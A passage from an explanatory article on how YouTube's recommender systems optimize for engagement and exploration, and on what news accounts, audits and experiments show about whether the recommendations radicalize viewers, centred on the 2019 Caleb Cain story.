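|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The increase of about 50% at the highest levels shows that the system had been overlooking future hits as well as videos with small audiences. The gap widened over time because creators in the test group made more videos that found an audience.

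To test how a larger pool of successful videos affects viewers' satisfaction, Su and colleagues shrank the pool instead, hiding a random part of the catalogue from 5% of traffic for four weeks. This significantly reduced the number of "satisfied daily active users", meaning people who visited that day and who, according to a survey model's prediction, would rate their experience well. The loss grew over time and was roughly proportional to the reduction in successful videos.

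Su and colleagues infer from this that adding successful videos would raise satisfaction. That is plausible but doesn't necessarily follow, because hiding videos at random removes some that people already love, while exploration adds videos to a catalogue that may already have plenty to watch. The researchers also warn that the benefit could level off.

A separate three-month test gave more direct evidence by comparing a model trained on data collected with exploration to one trained on data collected without it. Both models served viewers in the same way. The first produced higher satisfaction, and its advantage kept growing. YouTube's five-day tests of the REINFORCE system would have missed most of such an effect.

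Su and colleagues also built exploration into the ranker with a method called a neural linear bandit. For each video, the ranker normally predicts the chance that the viewer will finish it. The new method instead draws a score at random from a bell curve around the prediction (before converting it to a probability), with variance

$$\sigma^2\, \phi^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \phi$$

Here φ is the network's list of numbers for the viewer and video, and Σ accumulates such lists from past data. The variance is small when the past data include many similar cases. Suppose video A has a score of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the less familiar video B has a score of 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ordinary ranking always puts A first, while ranking by random draws puts B first about 35% of the time.

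In a six-week test on 0.3% of traffic, positive responses to recent videos rose 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age. People engaged with 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. In a test that also divided the catalogue, about 5% more videos found an audience, a much smaller increase than with reserved places.

### Hours, days and months

Google's papers from 2019 to 2023 all describe their aims as long-term, but they mean very different periods:

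| Work | Names YouTube as the platform? | Period that the reward covers | Longest period studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (2019) | Yes | 4 to 10 hours | Days |
| SlateQ (2019) | Yes | An undisclosed number of days | Three weeks |
| Rewards for new topics (2021) | No | Not stated | Six weeks |
| Surrogates for return visits (2022) | No | Two weeks of past viewing, or an undisclosed time until the next visit | Ten months of logs |
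| Exploration in the ranker (2023) | No | The current video | Three months |

The three later papers identify their platform only as a large commercial one with billions of users. Maystre and colleagues call the platform in the surrogate study a large video streaming service. The link to YouTube is strong because all three papers come from Google and two build directly on the REINFORCE system. Goodrow co-wrote the third, which concerns short videos. But the papers do not confirm that their methods ran on YouTube, or that the company kept them after the tests.

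Engineers considered outcomes over months in choosing which behavior to reward and in judging the results. None of these systems received a reward for something that happened months later. Rewarding earlier behavior as a surrogate makes training practical, but the system then optimizes for that behavior even where it no longer predicts the long-term outcome.

Maystre and colleagues at Spotify took a different approach, combining the chance that someone would try a podcast with a prediction of how often they would return to it over the following weeks. The new method chose a different podcast from the old method for 63% of users. For those users, it increased the listening minutes attributable to the recommendation by 81%, which is not the same as an 81% increase in total listening. The method suits podcasts better than single videos because people come back to a podcast for new episodes.

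### The recommender in 2025 and 2026

By October 2025, YouTube was using a language model to generate candidates. He and colleagues began with a model from Google's Gemini family and added a vocabulary of short codes that represent videos. They trained it further on a mixture of viewing histories and video information such as titles and captions. Finally, they taught it to produce the code of the video that a viewer clicked next, by minimizing

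$$-\sum_t r(\text{user}, \text{video}) \,\log P(\text{code}_t \mid \text{viewer's history and context, earlier codes})$$

The reward *r* is hand-designed. In one set of experiments, the engineers chose training examples partly by engagement and satisfaction, but He and colleagues don't publish the formula or say whether it includes anything that happens after the clicked video.

This objective resembles REINFORCE without the off-policy correction, so in principle it favors videos that older recommenders showed often. The model also selects the most probable codes when it serves viewers, because random choices were more diverse but performed worse.

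Even so, it spread its recommendations more widely than the best existing generator, with 95% of its impressions going to 2.6 times as many different long videos and 13 times as many Shorts. The codes probably help, because a new video shares parts of its code with familiar ones.

For long videos, people clicked on the new model's recommendations 1.42 times as often but watched for 0.72 times as long per view. Multiplying the two gives a watch time per impression 1.02 times the old figure, so the two generators would have scored almost the same under YouTube's 2016 formula. People also watched a larger fraction of each video, which suggests that the new model favored shorter ones. When YouTube added the model's picks to the existing pool, its satisfaction measure rose by 0.06% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts.

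It is unclear whether YouTube still uses REINFORCE. He and colleagues say the existing generator supplied a majority of impressions and had been highly optimized since early work such as the 2019 REINFORCE paper, so it is in some sense a descendant of that system. But it uses a Transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, instead of the original recurrent network, and they do not say how they trained it. The new model learns by supervised prediction.

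### Evidence from the courts

Lawsuits over addictive design have made some of YouTube's internal goals public, but the plaintiffs had less reason to expose how it calculates rewards. Section 230, a US law, protects companies from liability for content that other people post, so the lawyers in the Los Angeles case focused on features such as autoplay, according to Fortune (2026).

In that trial, Goodrow defended the billion-hour target as a measure of value to users, Dinzeo (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex. He said YouTube wanted people to find what they wanted "as quickly as possible", according to The Star. The plaintiff's lawyer argued that features including autoplay had put users on a "treadmill of continuous checking" (Fox 41 Yakima, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*, 2026). An increase in return visits could fit either description, so visit counts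 alone cannot settle the argument.

Exhibits from a separate group of federal cases are more specific. The advocacy group Tech Oversight published a selection of them in *YouTube* (2026). In strategy papers from 2019, YouTube staff wrote that driving more frequent daily use was "not well aligned with our efforts to improve digital wellbeing". Staff were therefore discussing daily use as a goal, and saw a conflict with well-being, two years before the first of Google's papers on return visits. Tech Oversight concludes that YouTube chose usage over health, but the quoted passage does not record a decision.

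Other documents show what the company knew about heavy use. A 2018 strategy paper estimated that about 10% of YouTube's users aged 13 to 24, or 32 million people, habitually watched for more than two hours a day. In a 2024 draft on teenagers' well-being, staff named two main problems: low-quality recommendations that could make unhealthy beliefs or behavior seem normal, and long, unintended sessions that displaced sleep or time with friends.

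The line "Goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction" in the selection is weak evidence about the recommender. It comes from a 2012 email with review notes on an app for creators, and the excerpt does not show that it was company policy.

None of the published exhibits gives a reward formula, a discount factor or the ranker's weights for its goals. More details may emerge, since hundreds of lawsuits against social media companies are still producing internal documents and expert reports, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk II* (2026).

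## The 2019 dispute over "Reinforce" and one viewer's radicalization

In June 2019, The New York Times ran a front-page story, *The Making of a YouTube Radical*, about Caleb Cain, a 26-year-old from West Virginia who had moved from liberal views to the far right while watching YouTube and had since turned against the far right. The reporter, Kevin Roose, traced part of Cain's path to a series of changes in YouTube's recommender. The latest was the REINFORCE system, which Roose called "Reinforce." YouTube denied that its recommendations led people to extremes. The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips objected that the public debate gave too much weight to the algorithm and too little to the people who made the videos and the people who wanted them.

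### Tufekci's thesis and Chaslot's data

Tufekci (2018), in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, had made the same charge in the same newspaper fifteen months earlier. While using YouTube to check quotations from Donald Trump's rallies during the 2016 campaign, she noticed that it had begun to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She then opened another account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and YouTube soon directed her to left-wing conspiracy theories, including claims that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

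Tufekci did not think anyone at Google had planned this. Google earns more from advertising when people stay longer, and she suspected that a program built to keep them watching had come to recommend more extreme material than they started with because they are drawn to it. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sweeter and fattier food until its customers' tastes adjust.

She argues that recommendations escalate and that viewers' tastes follow. Her informal trials tested only the first claim, and she doesn't report how many videos she watched or how many recommendations were milder than the video before. She gives no data for the second claim, only the restaurant comparison.

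She wrote that good data was scarce, and she relied on data from Guillaume Chaslot, the former YouTube engineer. Chaslot had written a program that searched for a phrase, picked a video from the results and followed several layers of "Up Next" recommendations. He published a first analysis a few weeks after the 2016 election, according to The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022). He found that the program was many times more likely to end up with a pro-Trump video, whether it began with a pro-Clinton or a pro-Trump one. He later tracked other subjects. On April 1, 2018, he found that the videos YouTube recommended most on whether the earth is flat or round most often featured words such as "flat", "proof" and "secret", MIT Technology Review (2018) reported.

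The Guardian's *'Fiction is outperforming reality'* (2018) explained that the program had no viewing history, so it recorded what YouTube recommended to a new viewer. This kept one person's habits from distorting the results, but the data can't show what YouTube recommended to someone like Cain, whose recommendations drew on thousands of videos he had already watched.

The election result is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If 80% of the widely watched election videos favored Trump, a recommender that chose among them at random would pick a pro-Trump video four times as often as a pro-Clinton one, whichever video it started from. Tufekci cites research finding that fake news during the campaign included much more pro-Trump than pro-Clinton material. She took this as a further sign that YouTube favored incendiary content, but it could equally mean that there was more pro-Trump material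 to recommend.

Tufekci's column cites as evidence an analysis Chaslot had done more than a year earlier. Chaslot also helped with the Wall Street Journal investigation she cites. Later writers sometimes treated the two as separate sources. Medium's *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine* says Chaslot corroborated Tufekci's theory after she stated it.

### Cain's path to the right and back

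The 2019 article added the story of one viewer, Cain, and a log of what he had watched. Cain's conservative Christian grandparents raised him in a former industrial region of Appalachia. He cared about social justice and worried about inequality. After dropping out of community college, he was broke and depressed, and he looked for help on YouTube. In late 2014, the site recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian talk-show host who mixed advice on dating and job interviews with attacks on feminism.

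Over the next two years Cain found a circle of right-wing creators and watched dozens of clips by some of them. He took a job packing boxes in a warehouse, where he could listen to podcasts and videos all day, and at night he fell asleep to more. By Roose's account, his transformation was complete by the night of the 2016 election. Afterward he moved to channels run by open white nationalists. He told Roose that he never accepted Holocaust denial or the idea of a white ethnostate, but he came to believe that innate differences in IQ explained racial disparities and that Muslim immigrants threatened Western civilization.

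In 2018 Cain's recommendations began to include videos by left-wing creators who had adopted the combative titles and mocking humor of the right. These creators often answered right-wing videos directly so that YouTube would recommend their replies to the same audience. Cain watched one of his favorite far-right activists debate Steven Bonnell, who calls himself Destiny. He had come to cheer for her but reluctantly decided that Bonnell had won. He then worked through the videos of Natalie Wynn, a former academic philosopher known as ContraPoints, and found that she used research to answer arguments he had accepted. By 2019 he was running his own left-wing channel and still watching dozens of videos a day.

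To back up his memories, Cain gave Roose a log of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches. This is far more evidence than most accounts of radicalization have, but the log starts in 2015, so the Molyneux recommendation of late 2014 rests on his memory. He watched nearly 4,000 videos in 2016 and fewer than half as many in 2015, so more than half of the log must date from after the election, when he already held his new views. Roose doesn't report how many of the videos Cain reached through recommendations. The log contains roughly one search for every five videos, and the creators constantly appeared on each other's shows, so he had other ways to find new channels.

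Cain's return from the right complicates any claim that the recommender favored one political side. Roose acknowledges that YouTube's algorithm had no built-in preference for extreme politics and could steer people in very different directions. If recommendations influenced Cain, they seem to have led him toward whoever was making lively videos on the subjects he already followed.

### Where Reinforce fits in the chronology

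Roose attributes the viewer's radicalization to alienation, persuasive creators and YouTube's own decisions. In his account, YouTube's switch to watch time in 2012 suited right-wing creators because many already made long video essays or filmed their podcasts. A month later, YouTube let all creators earn money from ads, which gave them a reason to produce more. In 2015, Google's AI research group, Google Brain, began rebuilding the recommender around neural networks. Current and former employees told Roose that the new system tended to pigeonhole people, who eventually got bored. The researchers then turned to reinforcement learning to keep viewers longer by leading them to new parts of YouTube.

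Roose describes the result as "a kind of long-term addiction machine". He argues that it again helped the far right, whose creators were skilled at reaching people through other interests. A video about left-wing bias in a *Star Wars* film, for example, could introduce film fans to a political channel.

How much of this could have affected Cain depends on when each system went live, and YouTube has not published a launch date for REINFORCE. The paper by Chen and colleagues appeared in December 2018 and describes the system as already in production. Papers were due on August 15, 2018, according to the conference's EasyChair listing, so the researchers had probably run most of their live experiments by then. In February 2019, Minmin Chen, the lead author, called Reinforce YouTube's most successful launch in two years, which would put the launch no earlier than about February 2017. An early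 version may have served some viewers before that, but there is no published account of one.

| Date | Cain | YouTube's recommender |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | | Watch time becomes the leading goal |
| Late 2014 | Sees his first Molyneux video | |
| 2015 | Moves on to other right-wing creators | Google Brain begins the neural rebuild |
| November 2016 | Transformation complete, by Roose's account | |
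| 2017 to August 2018 | Starts getting left-wing videos in 2018 | REINFORCE probably launches |
| February 2019 | | Chen describes the launch in a talk |

Only the change to watch time came before Cain's first Molyneux video. YouTube introduced the neural networks while he was moving right, and they may have sped up that move. REINFORCE almost certainly came too late to have contributed. If it influenced him at all, the dates better fit his turn to the left, though nothing in the article shows which system recommended Bonnell or Wynn. Roose doesn't say outright that Reinforce radicalized Cain, but a reader who sees it described as an "addiction machine" halfway through Cain's story could easily conclude that it did.

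The label also overstates what the published system did. "Long-term" meant a period of hours, and a separate model decided which of the system's picks viewers saw. Roose writes that the system predicted which recommendations would expand people's tastes, but the 2019 paper describes no reward for unfamiliar material as such. Google's researchers first described one in 2021.

### "A different state"

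Roose found Chen's talk on YouTube, where the recording had fewer than a thousand views, and asked experts to help him with the technical language, according to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm*. The sentence that drew the most attention was "We can really lead the users toward a different state", which Chen contrasted with recommending familiar content. Roose quotes it without the surrounding sentences, so it is unclear what she was explaining.

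To many readers it sounded like a confession. Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, called it a boast and wondered whether people in Silicon Valley were trying to sound like super-villains. But "state" is also the technical term for the recommender's summary of a viewer, which changes with every click. In this sense, getting a tennis fan to click on a jazz video leads them to a different state.

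The technical meaning makes the remark less sinister but not harmless. Chen and colleagues write that the state represents their belief about a user's evolving interests. It changes in the same way whether the tennis fan always liked jazz and the recommender has just detected it, or the fan has only now come to like it. Chen also said, in Roose's paraphrase, that the algorithm was already starting to alter users' behavior. She could have meant either kind of change, and the two couldn't be distinguished using the system's data.

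The figure from the talk doesn't quite match the paper either. Roose reports that sitewide views rose by nearly 1%, whereas the top-K test raised viewing time by 0.85% and slightly lowered the number of videos viewed. Roose or Chen may have used "views" loosely for viewing time, since Roose adds that the gain could mean millions more hours of viewing a day. Or Chen may have been giving the combined effect of several changes, which the paper doesn't report.

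After listening to the recording, a YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning but denied that it was the most successful change in two years. He said the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by neutralizing a bias toward popular videos. The paper partly supports his account, since the off-policy correction moved nominations well away from the most popular videos.

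However, the researchers report no direct measure of accuracy. The reply also doesn't address the worry about extremism, because less popular videos include lectures on race as well as on tennis technique, and the paper doesn't break down its results by subject. YouTube officials told Roose that in their own tests, people who watched an extreme video got more moderate recommendations on average, but the officials declined to share the data or give an example.

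Karl Higley, an engineer who works on recommender systems, largely agrees with YouTube that the exploration in REINFORCE is meant to make recommendations more accurate, not to change anyone's tastes. This is a convincing account of the published design, because Chen and colleagues justify exploration by the training data it yields.

But the recommender could still change tastes unintentionally. Suppose it shows a political video about *Star Wars* to a thousand film fans to learn who likes it. Thirty of them watch it, and five then spend the evening on the same channel. The engineers wanted only a better estimate, yet five people have a new interest, and the system has learned to recommend that video to people like them. Higley's reading rules out a plan to change tastes but leaves open how often they change anyway. Chen, at least, seems to have regarded moving viewers beyond what they already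 knew as an achievement.

### Supply and demand

In a 2019 working paper, Munger and Phillips disputed the importance of the algorithm. They mockingly called the prevailing account the "Zombie Bite" theory because it treats far-right videos as an infection that the recommender spreads among otherwise moderate people. They argued that the audience already existed but had lacked videos that matched its views. Horta Ribeiro (2019), who studied radicalization on YouTube and whose work they criticized, replied that they had touched on a key issue.

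*Right-Wing YouTube*, the published version (Munger and Phillips, 2022), lists the recommender as one of several reasons for the supply of such videos. Another is that they take little work to make. One person may be able to record an hour of video in an hour by talking to a camera, while an hour of text can take days to write. Creators who lose advertising can live on donations. The psychologist Jordan Peterson's page on the crowdfunding site Patreon brought in upwards of $33,000 a month before he closed it. Fans can also pay to have a message read aloud during a live broadcast, which rewards creators for building a small, devoted following.

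On the demand side, Munger and Phillips point to lost jobs, isolation and distrust of institutions, which make people more receptive to the far right. They also point to the growing number of hours in which people can listen but not read. Cain fits this description closely. He was lonely, had little money and wore headphones all day at the warehouse, and his viewing more than doubled in the year he took a job like that. These circumstances could explain the increase without any change to the recommender.

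In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, Munger asks how different the algorithm would have had to be to prevent Cain's radicalization. Molyneux was popular, so almost any method of recommending videos might have brought him to Cain's attention. Munger bets that the result would have been much the same if Cain had simply played all of Molyneux's videos in order of popularity, or if YouTube had run one show after another as Fox News does. He adds that from about 2013 to 2017, English-language YouTube had plenty of far-right videos in the style Cain liked and hardly any left-wing ones, so a recommender that correctly identified his taste had little else to recommend. When left-wing creators learned the style, Cain began to see their videos too.

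This explains the timing of both of his conversions, which Roose's sequence of algorithms does not. Munger could agree with Ditum that Cain would probably never have found the far right without YouTube, because taking away YouTube would take away the videos as well as the recommender. Munger could also accept a study that Roose cites by Bellingcat, an investigative news site, which found that members of far-right chat rooms named YouTube more often than anything else as the cause of their conversion. They could have meant a recommendation, a link from a friend or a creator they admired.

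But Munger's bet is unproven, and parts of his account weaken the claim that the demand was already there. He accepts that Cain did not start out xenophobic and that creators helped shape what Cain wanted. A lonely man's demand for self-help is very different from a demand for white nationalism. If Molyneux's videos turned one into the other, it mattered which self-help video YouTube showed Cain. Other advice was available in 2014, and he might have gone elsewhere, at least for a time, if YouTube had recommended a different speaker.

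Munger and Phillips also examined overall viewing, sorting right-wing channels into conservatives, the "alt-lite" and the white nationalist alt-right. They found that views of extreme-right videos had been falling since mid-2017. YouTube did not begin demoting such material until January 2019, so the demotion can't have started the decline. Most of the growth in right-wing video over the previous two years came from mainstream conservatives.

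The decline was under way when REINFORCE probably launched, which also counts against the idea that the system brought the far right a surge of viewers. This evidence is not decisive, because YouTube was also cutting off advertising income to extreme channels, and viewing might have fallen faster under the old recommender. Munger and Phillips concede that outsiders can't tell how much of a video's audience comes from people's interest and how much from the algorithm. Total views also can't show what happened to individuals, because an audience that gains new recruits still shrinks if more people leave than join.

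In *The YouTube Apparatus*, a later work, Munger describes radicalization as a process in which creators and audiences push each other further, because creators can see at once which videos earn views, likes and comments. Molyneux's career is consistent with this. While Cain was watching, Molyneux moved from self-help and criticism of feminism toward "race realism", invited white nationalists onto his show and gained viewers. Someone who subscribed to him in 2014 and ignored every recommendation after that would still have watched more and more extreme videos.

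## What audits and experiments found about radicalization

The charge that YouTube radicalizes its viewers combines four claims:

1. YouTube recommends extreme videos.
2. The recommendations grow more extreme as a viewer follows them.
3. Viewers click on them and so watch extreme videos they would otherwise have missed.
4. Viewers' beliefs change as a result.

Any of these claims can be true without the next one being true. A recommendation that nobody clicks on changes no one's viewing, and some people watch far-right videos to laugh at them. Cain's story seems to fit all four claims, but each claim needs different evidence, and most studies test only one or two.

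None of the studies isolates the REINFORCE system, because outsiders can observe only what the whole recommender shows.

### Who gets extreme recommendations

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) sorted 349 channels into four groups. Alt-right channels promote white supremacist ideas, such as a whites-only state. Alt-lite channels reject white supremacy but often entertain related ideas. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose circle of academics and podcasters, including Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. Large media channels served as a comparison.

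Between May and July 2019, the researchers collected about 2.5 million video recommendations from these channels without logging in. Alt-right videos made up 0.13% of the recommendations beside alt-lite videos, 0.03% of those beside Intellectual Dark Web videos, and practically none of those beside media videos. YouTube also suggested other channels on each channel's page, and about 3% of the suggestions on alt-lite pages were for alt-right channels.

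Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, studied 816 political channels, most with more than 10,000 subscribers. They also collected recommendations without logging in, and estimated how many times viewers of one channel saw recommendations for another:

$$\text{impressions}_{A \to B} = \frac{\text{recommendations from } A \text{ to } B}{\text{all recommendations from } A} \times \text{views of } A \times 10$$

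The 10 stands for the top ten recommendations beside each video. If a fifth of the recommendations beside channel A's videos lead to channel B, and A gets 1,000 views, the estimate is 2,000 impressions.

Ledwich and Zaitsev found that 51% of recommendations beside videos from centrist and left-leaning mainstream media led to the same category, 18% to the partisan left and 11% to the partisan right. Fox News received over half of all recommendations for the partisan right. Channels they classified as white identitarian or conspiracist received almost no recommendations from anywhere, and even people watching those channels got recommendations mostly for larger, more conventional ones. They concluded that YouTube "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content.

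In *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, McCann objects that Ledwich and Zaitsev's results apply only to new viewers, because their simulated visitor had no viewing history. Ledwich and Zaitsev had acknowledged that logged-in viewers might get different recommendations, but they doubted the difference would be drastic and cited Zhao and colleagues' description of the ranker. McCann points out that this description lists the viewer's history among the ranker's inputs. The objection is sound. In preliminary tests for *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues found that recommendations matched an account's viewing history differently when the account was logged out, so they ran all their experiments logged in.

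Studies that include viewing history find more extreme recommendations, at least for people who already watch extreme videos. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* describes an experiment on YouTube, Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Of the three, only YouTube promoted extreme material after an account had engaged with far-right content.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on what real people see. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 American adults let a browser extension record the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them, for a median of 133 days. The researchers used lists from earlier studies and watchdog groups to identify 290 "extremist" channels and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized.

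On alternative videos, 48% of recommendations were for other alternative videos, and on extremist videos, 41% were for other extremist videos. Recommendations for either kind were very rare on mainstream news and all other videos, which made up about 97% of viewing. YouTube therefore often recommended alternative and extremist videos, but mainly to people who were already watching them.

These results also depend on how researchers classify channels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues label Stefan Molyneux's channel alt-lite, Ledwich and Zaitsev label it white identitarian, and Chen, Nyhan and colleagues label it extremist. All three studies label whole channels, so the Molyneux self-help video that YouTube recommended to Cain in 2014 would get the same label as his later videos on race.

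### Whether recommendations escalate

To test for escalation, researchers follow recommendations from video to video and record where they lead. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a viewer who started at a channel and followed five recommendations, each chosen at random in proportion to how often YouTube had made it. With channel recommendations, the viewer reached an alt-right channel in about 4% of runs that started from the alt-lite and 1.5% of runs that started from the Intellectual Dark Web. With video recommendations, the chance from the alt-lite was about 0.05%.

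Even 0.05% is probably too high for an ordinary viewer, because the video simulation did not let the viewer leave the 349 channels. In the data, 81% of the recommendations beside alt-lite videos led outside those channels. If that share applied at every step, a viewer free to leave would stay within them for all five steps in about one walk in 4,000.

Haroon and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, argue that audits using simulated viewers with no watch history probably underestimate how often recommendations lead to extremes. They used sock puppets, automated accounts that first watch a set of videos so that YouTube can infer their interests. Their 2023 version describes 100,000 of these accounts. Recommendations matched each account's politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew closer as they followed successive recommendations. The recommendations did not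 become meaningfully more extreme in ideology, but a growing share came from channels in problematic categories such as the alt-right and conspiracy theories. That share never exceeded 2.5%, though more than a third of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation.

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022) had more than 500 people use their own accounts to follow a fixed rule, such as always clicking the first recommendation, for 20 videos. The recommendations became slightly narrower in ideology and moved slightly to the right on average, but very few people ended up with a series of extreme videos. The recommendations reflected each person's real history, but a rule replaced their choices, so the study tested where YouTube leads people rather than what they would choose to watch.

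#### Bots that copy real viewers

To compare YouTube's recommendations with viewers' own choices, Hosseinmardi and colleagues took viewing histories from a panel of Americans who had let the research firm Nielsen record their desktop browsing from October 2021 to December 2022. They selected 125 histories of 120 videos each. In 32, the viewer watched mostly centrist news, and in the other 93, the viewer's news came largely from the far right. The researchers deliberately overrepresented far-right histories, which made up only about 1% of the full sample.

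For each history, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos. One then watched the person's remaining 60, while the other three each followed a rule. One always took the top recommendation beside the current video, one picked at random from the top 30 beside it, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. All four had given YouTube the same information through the first 60 videos, so any later difference came from whether an account followed the person's history or a rule.

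The researchers gave each channel a partisan score, with an average of zero and higher scores further to the right. They subtracted the average score of the rule-following account from that of the account copying the person:

$$\hat y^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{person}} - y^{\text{rule}}$$

A positive result means that the person watched more right-wing videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.08, so the estimates from their regression can be converted as follows:

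| Rule | Estimated gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Top recommendation beside the video | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random recommendation beside the video | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random recommendation on the homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 |

On average, blindly following recommendations led to more moderate viewing than people's own choices did. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for those who watched the most far-right videos. Another experiment, using far-left viewing histories, gave similar results.

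Hosseinmardi and colleagues also report that paths became neither more nor less extreme as they went on, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Their table gives the change in the gap per video as 0.000. A change that rounds to zero at three decimal places could still add up to 0.03 over 60 videos, which would be as large as the estimated gap for the top recommendation.

A more basic problem is that the person's path already includes videos that YouTube recommended. Suppose every page recommends 20 videos, two of them far-right. An account that picks at random will choose a far-right video 10% of the time, while a viewer who always picks one will watch only far-right videos, all of them recommended by YouTube. The method attributes the whole difference to the viewer's preference. The result shows that the viewer chooses more extreme videos than YouTube typically offers, but not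 that the viewer would have found them without the recommender.

In another experiment, accounts watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the recommendations beside the current video after about 30 centrist videos, however long the far-right history was. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after a longer far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

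### Whether viewers follow

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined 72 million comments from nearly 6 million users to find people who had moved toward the far right. They checked whether people who had commented only on alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in a given period later commented on alt-right ones. Of the people in this group in 2017 whom the researchers could still track in 2018, about 12% had commented on at least one alt-right video by then, including about 8% who had commented on only one or two. The 12% amounted to more than 60,000 people, or about 5% of the original group of 1.25 million. People who had commented only on media channels were much less likely to go on to comment on alt-right videos.

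About 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on videos from the milder groups. Most of the milder channels' commenters never commented on an alt-right video, but those channels had far larger audiences, so the minority who did still made up much of the alt-right's commenters.

Ledwich and Zaitsev object to using comments as evidence because few viewers comment and those who do may be hostile. Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views but only about 10,000 comments. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had anticipated the concern about hostility. They read 900 randomly chosen comments and found only five that could count as criticism of the video. Their study is good evidence that some people moved toward extreme channels, but comments don't show whether people found the videos through a recommendation, a search or a friend. The researchers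 say their data offer little insight into why people moved.

#### What a browsing panel recorded

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used an earlier Nielsen panel that recorded how people reached each video. The panel covered 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019 and more than 21 million video views. Viewers whose political news on YouTube came mainly from the far right made up about 0.05% of users. Their number peaked in late 2016 and then declined slightly, but far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%.

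The researchers identified the page each person had visited just before a video:

| Type of video | Another YouTube video | YouTube homepage | Outside website | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far right | 36% | 8% | 41% | 6% |
| Center | 32% | 9% | 40% | 14% |
| Left | 40% | 11% | 34% | 10% |

Recommendations appear both beside videos and on the homepage, so they could account for up to about 44% of far-right views in this table, compared with 41% of centrist views and 51% of left-leaning views. Far-right videos did not depend unusually heavily on recommendations. The true share for recommendations may be higher, though, because the panel could not detect videos that YouTube had started in a background tab.

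Far-right videos appeared slightly more often near the beginning of long viewing sessions, and sessions with more videos had a smaller share of them. If recommendations escalated over an evening, these videos should have appeared more often late in long sessions. People in the far-right group were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take this as a sign that people brought their preferences to YouTube, but the correlation doesn't show which came first, and some of them may have developed their interest in those websites through YouTube.

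Hosseinmardi and colleagues also used the panel to test whether "anti-woke" channels, a category that includes much of the Intellectual Dark Web, lead people to the far right. In a typical month, 2% of the anti-woke audience moved to the far-right group, while 6% of the far-right group moved the other way. They conclude that their data do not support the idea of a gateway. But the two audiences differ in size, and if the anti-woke audience was three times as large, the same number of people moved in each direction. At 2% a month, about a fifth of the anti-woke audience would move over a year if different people moved each month, but far fewer would if the same few people kept switching.

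People who watched at least four far-right videos in one session later watched about 31 seconds more far-right material a day than similar people who had not. The panel data alone could not show whether the viewers' interests had changed or YouTube had responded by recommending more far-right videos. In the later bot experiments, bots that followed recommendations after such a session watched videos that were less partisan than those the real users watched. This suggests the session was mostly a sign of the viewers' growing interest.

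#### Counting "rabbit holes"

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues could see both the recommendations and the clicks, which allowed them to count what critics call rabbit holes. They began with every click on a recommendation for an alternative or extremist video, then added stricter conditions:

| Condition added at each step | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
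| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1% of participants, about 12 people, met all four conditions and ended up at an extremist channel. Participants who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93% of views of alternative videos and 85% of views of extremist ones.

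The last two conditions keep the count low. If YouTube recommended a channel to someone in 2017 and that person subscribed, everything they watched on that channel in 2020 would count as a subscriber's choice, even though a recommendation first led them there. The researchers acknowledge that people susceptible to these videos may already have found them before 2019, and they describe their count as a lower bound.

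Their data also show that viewers chose the more extreme recommendations more often than chance would predict. Beside extremist videos, 54% of the recommendations were for alternative or extremist videos, but these made up 74% of the recommendations people followed. Because the recommender offered many of these videos and viewers also favored them, the result doesn't fit well with either the "rabbit hole" account or the view that recommendations are irrelevant.

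### Whether beliefs change

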